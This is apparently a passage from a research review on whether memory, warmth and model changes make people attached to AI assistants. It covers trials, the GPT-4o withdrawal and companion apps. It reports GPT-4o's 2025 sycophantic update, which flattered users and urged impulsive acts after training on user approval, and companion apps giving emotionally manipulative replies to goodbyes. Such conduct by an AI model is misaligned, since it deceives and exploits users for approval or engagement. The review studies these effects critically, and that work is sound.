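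Everyone first filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, life events, hobbies, politics and values. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

- The control version had no information from outside the current conversation.
- The memory version received a summary of all the participant's earlier sessions, which the researchers' software rewrote after each day.
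- The survey version received a written profile based on the questionnaire.

People grew closer to the AI at about the same rate whichever version they used. In the control group, closeness rose by 0.15 points per session (d = 0.19, where d is the difference in standard deviations), or about 0.6 points between the first day and the last. Average closeness over the five days was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile. The difference between memory and control was tiny (d = 0.03) and not statistically significant.

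Participants noticed the personalisation but didn't feel any closer to the assistant. They rated the memory version 0.80 points more personalised than the control (d = 0.67) and the survey version 0.94 points more (d = 0.79).

Every session was a new conversation, so the control version retained nothing about the participant from the day before, yet closeness kept growing. This fits poorly with social penetration theory. However, participants still remembered the earlier conversations, and users also learn how an AI tends to respond. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes a 14-day study of a companion agent called PAIR, in which people's opening descriptions of what had happened became about 3% shorter each day while their ratings of its helpfulness rose. The researchers connect this to users' growing familiarity with PAIR's responses. PAIR also had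 memory, however, so some users may have written less because it already had the background.

The DeepMind trial is weaker evidence that repeated conversations cause closeness. Everyone had five sessions, so there was no comparison group with fewer. If participants discussed the topics in the order the researchers list them, the conversations also became more personal during the week.

### Where personalisation did make a difference

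Participants in all three groups described their conversations as equally intimate, but those with memory may have revealed more. The number of pieces of personal information in people's messages rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group, a statistically significant difference in trend. The difference in average counts (3.34 against 3.04) just missed significance. People may have trusted the memory version more, or its references to earlier conversations may have prompted them to share updates. If an AI mentions a user's earlier quarrel with a sister, the natural response is to report what the sister did next.

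Oddly, after the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined than the control group to accept and act on the AI's suggestions, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the survey profile. The researchers suggest that an AI that seems to know someone too soon can feel intrusive. That could explain the survey group's reaction but not the memory group's, because on the first day there was nothing to remember. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the cause may be the instructions, which differed between the personalised and control versions. Among other differences, only the printed instructions for the personalised versions tell the model to match the user's tone and avoid projecting emotions onto them.

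The trial therefore compared an AI that had memory and some extra instructions with one that had neither. The extra instructions are less of a problem for the closeness results, since the memory and control groups felt about equally close to the AI after the first session, when only the instructions differed.

Participants also rated how comfortable they would be asking different sources for advice. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking a friend, an expert or an acquaintance. Comfort with human advisers had fallen in the control and memory groups but not in the survey group. The survey group scored 0.30 points higher than the control group for experts, a statistically significant difference, and 0.25 points higher for friends, a difference of borderline significance.

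The researchers suggest that advice based on a profile feels recognisably machine-like, and so is a poor substitute for a person, while an AI that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more human. But people who used the control version, which recalled nothing, also became less comfortable with human advisers, so memory can't have caused the drop. The trial also had no group without an AI, so five days of thinking about difficult relationships might have put people off asking friends for advice even if they hadn't used one.

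At the end of the week, the memory group agreed slightly less than the control group that it is acceptable to seek advice or care from chatbots, which points away from a deeper bond. The researchers did not correct this result, or the results on advice uptake and the disclosure count, for the number of tests they ran, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Four weeks with and without memory

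Kirk and colleagues tested memory alongside warmth and topic in their month-long UK trial. For 999 participants, GPT-4o summarised each day's conversation, recording facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, the advice they had received and anything the AI had disclosed about "itself". It then combined the daily summaries into weekly ones, and the software added them to the model's instructions. For the other 997 participants, the model began each conversation with no record of earlier ones.

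People noticed the difference even more clearly than in the DeepMind trial. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose AI had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 from those whose AI did not. But memory had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the AI, or on their emotional and social health. Kirk and colleagues describe its effects as mostly null, with improvements on some measures of the relationship.

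Memory moved people 3 points out of 100 towards seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool, and it made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious to them. Both effects were statistically significant, but a warm manner had much larger effects, of 14.5 and 11 points respectively.

Users can mistake warmth for memory. Among people whose AI remembered nothing, those with warm versions rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with cold versions. Kirk and colleagues think this illusion may be one reason why real memory added so little. It also casts doubt on users' own explanations, because someone who says they grew close to an assistant because it remembers them may be responding to its warm manner instead.

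### How much the null results can rule out

Neither trial shows that memory has no effect on closeness. The DeepMind team designed theirs to detect differences of about 0.30 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a small one. The most relevant figure is how much faster closeness grew with memory than without it. The estimate was 0.03 points per session with a standard error of 0.03, which gives a 95% range of roughly

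0.03 ± 1.96 × 0.03, or −0.03 to 0.09 points per session

Closeness grew by 0.15 points per session in the control group, so memory could have slowed this growth by about a fifth or sped it up by more than half. An effect at the upper end would matter, especially if it continued for months.

The most serious limitation is how short the trials were. After five days, an assistant has little to remember, and the user still remembers most of it too. Memory may matter more after a year, when an assistant can bring up a job interview that the user had half forgotten. Commercial products can also draw on far more material than these trials supplied, including years of chats, files and email.

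But the thinness of the summaries does not fully explain why people felt no closer. The survey profile drew on a questionnaire about people's values, life events and ambitions, which took a median of 26 minutes to complete. The model therefore had detailed information from the first day, and people still felt no closer. Perhaps closeness requires a shared history rather than a collection of facts, although the memory group had the beginnings of such a history and did no better.

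How the AI used its memory may have mattered more. The DeepMind team told the model to personalise subtly and never to state directly that it had a summary of past conversations. This subtlety is considerate in a product, but it may have removed what people find touching. A friend who asks "How did it go with your sister?" shows more clearly that they remember than one who silently picks a quiet restaurant. Under the theory of perceived responsiveness, asking the question should do more for closeness.

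### Earlier studies of remembering and confiding

An earlier experiment found that the promise of being remembered can put people off. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had 127 Americans talk to a chatbot for a few minutes on two consecutive days. One version introduced itself as a friendly stranger that would forget everything. The other called itself a companion that would remember and get to know them, and showed the first day's chat above the second day's. One conversation was about loneliness and relationships, and the other was about hobbies and tastes.

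When the chatbot asked about loneliness on the first day, people were more comfortable confiding in the stranger (5.9 out of 7) than in the companion (5.2). When it started with hobbies and asked about loneliness the next day, comfort did not differ significantly between the two, and people enjoyed the conversation about loneliness more with the companion (5.7 against 4.8). Some participants said the easy questions had helped them open up. Closeness rose between the two sessions, from 2.60 to 2.89 on a 7-point scale.

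This supports the idea that memory can have opposing effects. People may tell a stranger on a train things they would not tell a neighbour, because they will never see the stranger again. Marta may likewise find it easier to complain about her manager if she thinks the assistant won't remember it the next day. But Cox and colleagues changed several things at once, including the words "stranger" and "companion", so the effect may not be due to memory alone. Their sample was also small for the number of comparisons they made.

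Results from a real service are more favourable to memory. Jo and colleagues studied CareCall, a chatbot that phones socially isolated people in South Korea once a week for two or three minutes to ask how they are. It originally remembered nothing, but in September 2022 its developers gave it a memory for health, meals, sleep, places visited and pets. The researchers analysed 1,252 calls and compared 66 users of the version with memory to 81 users of the version without it. The first group gave more detail about their health. The more often CareCall referred to earlier calls, the more positively they tended to react, and some found this personal and supportive. Others lost interest when it kept asking about a chronic illness that had not changed, or felt uneasy about what it had stored.

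The two CareCall groups were not randomly assigned, so they may have differed in other ways. The researchers also measured what people disclosed and how they reacted, which isn't the same as closeness. The result fits the higher disclosure count in the DeepMind trial. An AI that remembers a user's sore knee can ask about it, and people generally answer such questions.

### Grief over a lost history

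Users' distress at losing an AI's memory seems to contradict the trials. Chen and colleagues interviewed 52 people who had bonds with an AI, and 25 compared losing their shared history to grief or to separation from someone close. Some of this distress was hypothetical, because the interviewers asked people how they would feel if the AI's entire chat history disappeared and it no longer knew them. People often overestimate how badly a loss will affect them. Some may also have dreaded the work of teaching the AI everything again. But ten of the 52 said they would be willing to train it from scratch, which suggests the stored history was only part of what they valued.

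Even if all the distress is real, it doesn't show that memory created the bond. An assistant's memory could do nothing to start a bond and still become precious once the bond exists. The two trials tested whether memory helps start a bond by giving some people an assistant with memory from the beginning. Neither trial took memory away from people who had come to rely on it.

### Simulated users who asked "How did you know?"

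In a simulation from November 2026, memory slightly changed how users treated an assistant, but the users were themselves language models. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, studied mind attribution, which means treating something as if it has thoughts, feelings or opinions. Models played both the user and the assistant in single conversations of up to ten exchanges. In half of the set-ups, the assistant received five everyday facts about the user, such as their working hours, and was told they came from earlier sessions. The researchers measured the share of the user's messages that attributed a mind to the assistant, for example by asking what it thought.

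Memory raised this share by an average of 3.2 percentage points, but the increase varied with the model playing the user. It was 9.2 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 3.8 for GPT-6-luna, 1.0 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and zero for OSim-8B, a model built to imitate people. Part of the increase came from simulated users asking how the assistant knew something about them, which counts as treating it as a mind that knows things. Without these questions, the average increase was 1.8 points.

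The simulated users had good reason to ask, because they had no earlier session to remember and nobody had told them that the assistant knew anything, so they didn't expect it to mention these facts. Marta, by contrast, would remember telling her assistant where she works. The simulation is closer to what might happen if an assistant mentioned, without warning, something it had found in her email.

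The simulation's results on the assistant's manner also differ from those of research on people. Instructing the assistant to put the user's comfort first and go along with them barely changed how much of a mind simulated users attributed to it, whereas warmth clearly made AI seem more conscious to real users in the UK trial. The two studies measured different things, but the difference is a reason not to rely on simulated users for the effect of memory either. Yan and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses to test on people.

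### What a decisive study would vary

A better trial would separate the effect of having memory from the effect of showing it. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) examines when and how an AI companion should use what it remembers, and the same question applies to assistants. One group could use an assistant with no memory, a second could use one that draws on its memory silently, and a third could use one that openly asks about things the user has mentioned before. The assistants would need otherwise identical instructions, to avoid the DeepMind trial's problem with advice. If only the third group became closer to the assistant, that would suggest people become attached when they can see that they are remembered. A company could then keep the practical benefits of memory while reducing the attachment it causes.

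The trial should last at least six months and let people use the assistant for their own work, since paid daily conversations about relationships are a poor guide to how someone grows fond of a tool. It would also have to be large. With two equal groups measured once, the number of people needed in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations is about

16 ÷ d²

A study would need about 180 people per group to detect a difference of 0.30, and 1,600 per group to detect a difference of 0.10. It would have to enrol more than that because some people will drop out over six months.

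The second half of the trial would test loss. After several months, the researchers could randomly assign participants to three groups. In the first, the assistant would lose its memory but keep its manner. In the second, it would keep its memory but become noticeably colder. In the third, it would stay the same. Participants would have to agree in advance to the possibility of these changes, and the researchers should keep a copy of each memory so that they could restore it. If participants whose assistant lost its memory still missed the old one after it had relearned the facts, that would show that the shared history itself had come to matter.

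Besides asking participants how close they feel to the assistant, the researchers should record whom participants turn to first after a bad day and whether they would switch to an equally good assistant that knows nothing about them. Offering them money to switch would give a rough estimate of how much they value their history with the current assistant. Comparing people who mainly confide in the assistant with people who mainly use it for spreadsheets would then help show how much of that value comes from affection and how much from the nuisance of starting again.

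## What happened when GPT-4o was withdrawn

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model that most people then knew as ChatGPT, and some users grieved publicly. Users of the companion products Replika and Soulmate had already mourned when companies changed or closed those services. ChatGPT, however, was a general-purpose assistant, and it kept running with a different model. The withdrawal therefore works as a natural experiment, since researchers did not arrange it but it changed users' circumstances much as a trial would.

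Users' reactions to the withdrawal of GPT-4o are hard to attribute to attachment alone. On the same day, OpenAI removed several other models and introduced a "router" that chose a model for each request, and many users disliked the loss of control, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nobody had measured beforehand how close these users felt to GPT-4o. Paying subscribers got the model back within days and other users did not, so comparing the two groups would have been useful, but the researchers who studied the episode did not separate them.

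### From release to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) calculates that it was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days, longer than any model except the original. Many people had never used ChatGPT with another model.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began to reverse it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had thought the new version felt slightly off, but the company launched it because users in small tests had liked it. The episode is unusually direct evidence,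 from a commercial assistant, that training on immediate approval can make a model more agreeable. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory feature had made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o without notice. Built In's *How OpenAI Alienated Its Best Users With ChatGPT-5* reports that when people opened an old conversation, ChatGPT switched it to the closest GPT-5 version. After OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the failure to keep offering it "a miss". Heath (2025) reported in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* that the "level of attachment" people had to GPT-4o surprised Turley.

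In late September, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o found that some replies came from another model. Turley said OpenAI was testing a system that could switch individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. His statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), acknowledged "strong reactions to 4o responses", so some users had noticed a difference before he explained it. They may have been watching for one, because OpenAI had announced on 2 September that it would start switching messages this way.

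OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates its appeal, since only paying subscribers could choose it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If 400 million people used ChatGPT on a given day (an invented number), 0.1% would still be 400,000 people.

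According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, some customers could still use GPT-4o after its retirement. Business and education customers had access inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and developers could still reach the model through the API, which lets other software connect to it.

### Losing a colleague and losing a friend

People who wanted the model back posted on X under #keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two coders read every post and applied ten labels, which Lai grouped into practical dependency and relational attachment. About 13% of posts expressed practical dependency, 27% expressed relational attachment, and 6% expressed both.

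Nearly half of the practical posts (93 of 192) were therefore also relational. One user described GPT-4o as "my partner in my creative business" and called its removal without notice a huge blow to that business. Someone in this position has lost both a working method and a familiar collaborator, and may be unable to say which loss hurts more. Marta, the invented accounts clerk, would face the same difficulty if she lost an assistant that she used to word her emails and also told about her day.

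However, some of this overlap comes from the labels. Lai's practical group includes a label for feeling respected, validated and understood, which the coders applied to 143 posts. That seems closer to perceived responsiveness than to getting work done. Only 55 posts (3.7%) mentioned productivity or automation. The relational share also depends on what counts as relational. The coders judged that a third of all posts treated the model as more than a tool, so the 27% classed as relational must leave out some of them.

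Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned private complaints into a protest about rights. She tested this by counting words in posts. Among the 31 posts with coercive language such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no mention of lost choice. Grief and betrayal were about equally common in both groups. The pattern fits reactance, the tendency to resist when someone takes away a freedom.

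The evidence for that step is thin. The 52% represents 16 posts, and the published examples suggest that the word lists may count some phrases twice, because "removed without consent" is an example of coercion and "consent" is one of rights language. The lists also caught only about an eighth of the posts in which human coders saw an explicit or coercive loss of choice. Lai treats the pattern as suggestive in the results but calls the loss of choice "a key catalyst" in the abstract, a stronger claim than the data support.

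### Reasons for keeping the model

Wu followed the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and collected 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify them. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for opposing changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons, so the shares for individual reasons add up to more than 100%.

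| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The model's style and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11.4% |
| Other | 1.6% |

The relationship was the most common reason, but most posts that gave a reason did not mention it. It appeared in about 15% of all classifiable posts.

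The sixth category covers help with work, study and creative projects, as well as memory and shared history. About 63% of its posts also cited trust or a relationship, compared with 37% of all posts that gave a reason. People who had built up a way of working with GPT-4o often described it in relational terms, as the theory of invested effort would predict. However, some overlap with relationships was likely anyway, because the category includes "shared history".

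Wu also found that, among posts that made demands, 46% included a call for OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, 42% included a demand for access to GPT-4o, and 21% included an objection to interventions in the model's behaviour, such as routing. Only 1% included a request for compensation or a similar remedy.

These percentages are provisional. Wu has so far reported reliability checks only for the reasons, using 200 posts, five language models and one human researcher. The researcher's agreement with the models was moderate for most reasons. The second to fifth reasons in the table are only about five points apart, so more accurate classification could easily change their order.

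### What hashtag posts leave out

The two studies of posts on X can show how people argued for GPT-4o, but not how many users cared about it. Users who preferred GPT-5 or were only briefly annoyed had no reason to write #keep4o, and the studies also miss those who grieved privately.

A few enthusiasts also wrote much of the material. The ten most active accounts in Lai's sample produced 28% of the posts, while more than half of the accounts posted only once. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's sample averaged about ten posts each and would amount to about one in 128,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. More people than that must have been upset, but we can't estimate how many from a hashtag.

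People also write differently when they are campaigning. A user who wants a company to reverse a decision may emphasize their grief because it is moving, or leave it out because they expect ridicule and think a consumer-rights argument will be taken more seriously. Wu treats the reasons as what people chose to say in public, which may differ from their motives.

### Complaints on Reddit

Posts on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT avoid part of this problem because people go there to discuss everything from login errors to poetry. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, studied 137,154 posts by 89,346 users from December 2022 to November 2025. Software identified recurring topics, and a language model then labelled each post.

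The share of posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both turned upwards around the release of GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues also designed a monitoring method called PuLSE to detect growing topics in incoming posts. When they replayed the old posts day by day, it raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, nine months before the withdrawal.

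The timing does not prove that GPT-4o caused the rise. The researchers allowed turning points only on the dates of 12 major releases, so a change that began a few weeks earlier or later would still have been assigned to one of those dates. ChatGPT's memory feature had arrived only a month before GPT-4o.

To see how much the backlash had to do with feelings, the researchers looked at posts from 7 to 14 August 2025. They found 1,332 that complained about GPT-5, about the removal of GPT-4o or about missing conversations. Of these, 164 already had a label for therapy or companionship, and a closer look at two kinds of complaint added another 242:

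(164 + 242) ÷ 1,332 = 30.5%

Dai and colleagues present this figure as a minimum, but the true share could be lower. Of the added posts, 169 came from a group that mixed stories about companion-like relationships with criticism of the emotional limits placed on models, and a person can dislike those limits without having a bond with a model. Counting only the 164 posts with the original labels gives 12%. On either count, most complaints about GPT-5 showed no sign of emotional engagement.

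The researchers contrast the 30.5% with OpenAI's finding that just under 2% of ChatGPT messages concern companionship or social and emotional issues. They see the gap as evidence that emotional use matters to people more than its frequency suggests. That is plausible, but the 30.5% is a share of complaints, not messages. People post when they feel strongly, so emotional losses would be overrepresented among complaints even if few people had suffered them.

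Of the posts about companionship, 6.6% mentioned a recent decline in ChatGPT's quality, compared with 1.0% of posts about therapy. The two groups were mostly separate, with more than 2,000 posts on each subject and only 364 on both. Someone who uses an assistant to get through a panic attack may accept any model that helps, while someone who thinks of it as a friend is more likely to notice when it changes.

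### Were the new models less empathic?

Many of the protesters said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as job loss, grief and a romantic approach to the AI. Three OpenAI models each went through every script five times, for a total of 2,100 replies. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 10 using criteria drawn from clinical psychology.

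| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but the differences in noticing danger and in avoiding advice that should come from a professional were. GPT-5-mini was better at the first and worse at the second. The researchers consider the results from a script about a 17-year-old who self-harms the most important for safety. In the second and third exchanges, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6, whereas GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8.

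Keeman and Keeman's study does not establish their conclusion that users misread a change in safety behaviour as a loss of empathy. The researchers told all three models to "be warm", which could hide the difference in default manner that users were complaining about. They also used GPT-5-mini, a small model, through the API, so they did not test ChatGPT as people used it in August 2025. Empathy scores near 9 left little room for differences, and no score covered humour, playfulness or creativity. The first author's company runs the automated judge, and nobody has yet compared the judge's scores with those of human clinicians.

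The researchers suggest that GPT-4o was more uneven than GPT-5-mini and that people remember the occasional brilliant reply. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and people showed it no comparable devotion. The researchers attribute this to o4-mini being mainly a developers' model, but it was also available in ChatGPT until OpenAI retired it on the same day as GPT-4o.

People may have been right that the models' manner had changed, even though the newer models can produce replies that look just as empathic on a clinical checklist. OpenAI said that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" and that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer manner made people feel much better understood without making the AI seem more helpful.

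Users' impressions are not a reliable measure either. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that in 22% of discussions about models on the forum for people with AI partners, members reported a drift in personality within the same version. One member wrote that ChatGPT had not been the same since GPT-4o's removal and return. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times, so some of these people may have detected real changes, while others may have been looking for changes because the removal had frightened them. A blind comparison, in which users talk to both models without knowing which is which, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

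### What grief reveals about the earlier bond

People had formed these bonds before GPT-4o was withdrawn. Posts about attachment peaked on Reddit in April 2025, four months earlier. Grief makes a bond visible, and it can reveal one that the user had not noticed. Someone might describe their assistant as a handy tool, for example, and recognize the attachment only when its voice changes.

But the strength of the reaction is a poor guide to the strength of the bond, because people often want a thing more once it has been taken away, and sudden change is itself upsetting. The second withdrawal offers a rough check on how much the suddenness mattered. Users had no warning in August 2025, but in February 2026 they had two weeks, and OpenAI had added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. If shock had been the main cause, the second reaction should have been milder, yet posting under #keep4o peaked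 around the February retirement. By then, however, the campaign had had six months to organise, and this time nobody expected the model to return.

In August, users kept their old conversations, at least in principle, but lost the model that had been writing the replies. If they had been attached mainly to the stored history, keeping it should have eased the loss, and for some it clearly did not. One user in Lai's sample, who had named the assistant Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This fits the trials in which a warm manner affected closeness more than memory did. The support is weak, because people comforted by their saved history had less reason to post, and 370 Reddit posts that week complained of lost or missing conversations.

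### Dependence or a reasonable objection

Some observers read the reaction as evidence of harmful dependence. One user wrote that GPT-4o had saved them from anxiety and depression and was "my everything". A person whose main source of comfort can vanish in a product update was already vulnerable before the update. Futurism's *What Obsession?* calls the model "uniquely sycophantic", and if that is right, some users had grown attached to being flattered. Wu notes that OpenAI listed reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Judging by the clinical comparison, the model that people trusted most in a crisis may also have been the most likely to miss one.

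The other reading is that people objected, reasonably, to losing something they valued without having any say. A patient who is upset that a clinic replaced her doctor of ten years without telling her is not addicted to the doctor. Subscribers had paid for GPT-4o and learned how it tended to respond, and some had built their work around it. In Wu's sample, a third of the posts that appealed to users' rights gave no other reason.

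Grief fits both readings. It does not establish dependence in the stricter sense, because none of these studies measured loss of control or harm. Both readings can also be true of the same person, because someone who relies too heavily on an assistant may still have a fair complaint about how the company removed it. The second reading has better support as a description of the whole protest, since so many posts were about fairness, quality or the lack of a good substitute. It fits less well for the people who called the model a lifeline.

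Evidence from before and after the withdrawal could settle more of this by showing whether the most distressed users had been seeing less of their friends, had tried to cut down their use, and felt better after a few weeks with another model. In Wu's data, posting gradually declined after the February retirement, but people stop posting when they recover, give up or move to another service.

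## How products built for companionship differ

A new ChatGPT user sees an empty text box, while a new Replika user names the companion and chooses its appearance before the first conversation. Muldoon and Parke (2025) note in *Cruel companionship* that companion products often have human-like avatars and adjustable personality traits. Their users therefore start with somebody to talk to, whereas Marta, the invented accounts clerk, started with an email.

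| Feature | Companion products | Do assistants have a version? |
|---|---|---|
| How the company presents it | As company; Replika's slogan is "The AI companion who cares" | No, companies mainly offer help with tasks |
| Character | One companion, as in Replika, or a choice of characters made by users, as in Character.AI | Partly; users can choose a tone or write a personality into the instructions |
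| Declared relationship | Replika users can make the companion a friend or a partner | Not as a setting, but users can declare one in conversation |
| Romantic or sexual content | Common, and sometimes only for paying customers | It varies; Anthropic trains Claude to discourage it |
| Messages the product sends first | Some products, including Replika, message users to start a chat | Partly; ChatGPT can send reminders and briefings |
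| Replies to a goodbye | Often an attempt to keep the user talking | Some replies end by offering more help |
| What customers pay for | Extra features and closer relationships; some apps also carry adverts | Mostly higher limits and more capable models |
| What success means to the company | Long conversations and users who return | Useful work, but also users who return |

Assistants have most of these features, at least in part. The clearest differences are in what the company promises and how it earns money. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined six companion apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. Five sold premium add-ons and three carried adverts. An app with adverts earns more the longer people talk, while a company that sells an assistant to Marta's firm for a fixed monthly fee earns the same however long she uses it.

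The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) describes companion products as "designed for attachment, not just engagement", but their business model rewards engagement more directly than attachment. De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps have sessions as long as those of computer games but lose a lot of users over time. If the products reliably created attachment, fewer people would leave.

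### How close users feel

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) asked 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit how close they felt to their companion and to various people, apps and brands. They answered by choosing one of seven pairs of circles, which ranged from barely touching to almost completely overlapping. On average, they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, and only a close family member ranked higher. Ratings of support and satisfaction followed the same order.

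Users of a general-purpose assistant, by contrast, ranked it below their human relationships, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of product, but people had chosen which kind to use, and someone who wants a partner is likely both to pick Replika and to get close to it. The institute's summary doesn't give the size of the gap or the number of assistant users.

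The Replika users were unusual in other ways. Around 37% regarded their companion as a partner, and 72% paid for a monthly subscription. They felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which suggests that the companion's high ranking partly reflects how distant they felt from other people.

A second survey in the same paper asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. They expected to be about as disappointed by the loss of their Replika (74.9 points out of 100) as by the loss of a favourite app (75.4). But they expected to mourn Replika more than any of the other products. Replika's mourning score was 64.0, compared with 46.6 for a favourite brand. The score for a pet was 74.8. The researchers recruited these users on Replika's official forums with help from its chief executive, and people are poor at predicting grief. Still,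 asking about disappointment and mourning separately could help research on assistants, where it is hard to tell users' affection for a product from the inconvenience of losing it.

The HAABI survey of Chinese users relies less on fans of one product. Chen and colleagues found that users of companion apps scored about half a standard deviation higher than users of general-purpose systems. The gap appeared on all four dimensions (0.31 to 0.49), so romance alone doesn't explain it. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen companion-app user would outscore a randomly chosen general-purpose user about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

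That comparison covered only people who already had a bond with their AI. The gap is probably wider among all users, because far more people use ChatGPT without feeling anything for it than use Replika that way.

Feeling close to an AI companion is not enough to show attachment in psychology's strict sense. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues that people who use companions show all four signs of attachment, including using the AI as a secure base, but the critical review that Dolan reported on found that existing studies do not establish this. The finding that users feel closer to Replika than to a friend fits either view, because the circles measure closeness and not what users do when frightened or upset.

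People with strong feelings for a companion aren't necessarily happier. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a study led by Yutong Zhang of Stanford in which the companion users who confided most had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. The blog says this reverses the rule that confiding brings people closer and does them good. But unhappy people have more to confide, and people with few friends have fewer people to confide in, so the same pattern could appear even if the companion did no harm.

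### Companionship scores for general models

Researchers can also compare products by testing how the underlying models reply. INTIMA, a benchmark that Hugging Face researchers published in 2025, consists of 368 messages like those that someone with an emotional bond to an AI might send. It classifies each reply by whether it encourages companionship, maintains a boundary or does neither. All four general models tested encouraged companionship much more often than they maintained a boundary. Kirk and colleagues likewise cite evidence that general models favour building a relationship over setting limits, and their own tests found that this tendency grew from 2023 to 2025.

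Such scores show that an assistant can behave like a companion when a user invites it to, but not how often users do. A benchmark of emotional messages also doesn't test how the model responds to a spreadsheet question, and most bonds with assistants seem to begin with practical requests like that. It is also unclear what a good score would be. If someone writes that the assistant is the only one who listens, a reply that just says it is software would maintain a boundary but might well make the person feel worse.

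### Replies to goodbyes

A task usually gives a conversation an end. Someone who wanted help with an email has a reason to close the window once it is sent. Someone who is just chatting has to decide when to stop, and the company may have a financial reason to delay that decision. The relationship has no obvious end either, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) lists this lack of an endpoint among the traits that can make companions harmful.

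De Freitas and colleagues tested how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the app and then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They ran this test 200 times per app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support well-being, produced no manipulative replies.

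About a third of the manipulative replies suggested the user was leaving too soon. Others implied the companion would suffer, pressed for an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. Some described the companion physically holding the user back.

The audit doesn't show that the companies wrote these replies on purpose. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous lover will naturally object when someone leaves. The paper's abstract also refers to "real farewells", although a language model wrote the user's messages and the final goodbye came from a prepared list.

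Most real conversations end without a goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish and with a companion from an earlier experiment. If 37.4% of goodbyes drew a manipulative reply, roughly 4% to 9% of conversations would include one. Someone who had one conversation a day would get such a reply every 12 to 23 days. But goodbyes were more common in long conversations, so the most engaged users would get manipulative replies more often.

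To measure the effect on staying, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to Jessie, a GPT-4-based companion, for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Each person got a randomly assigned reply and could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people imagined getting the reply and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

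| Jessie's reply | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
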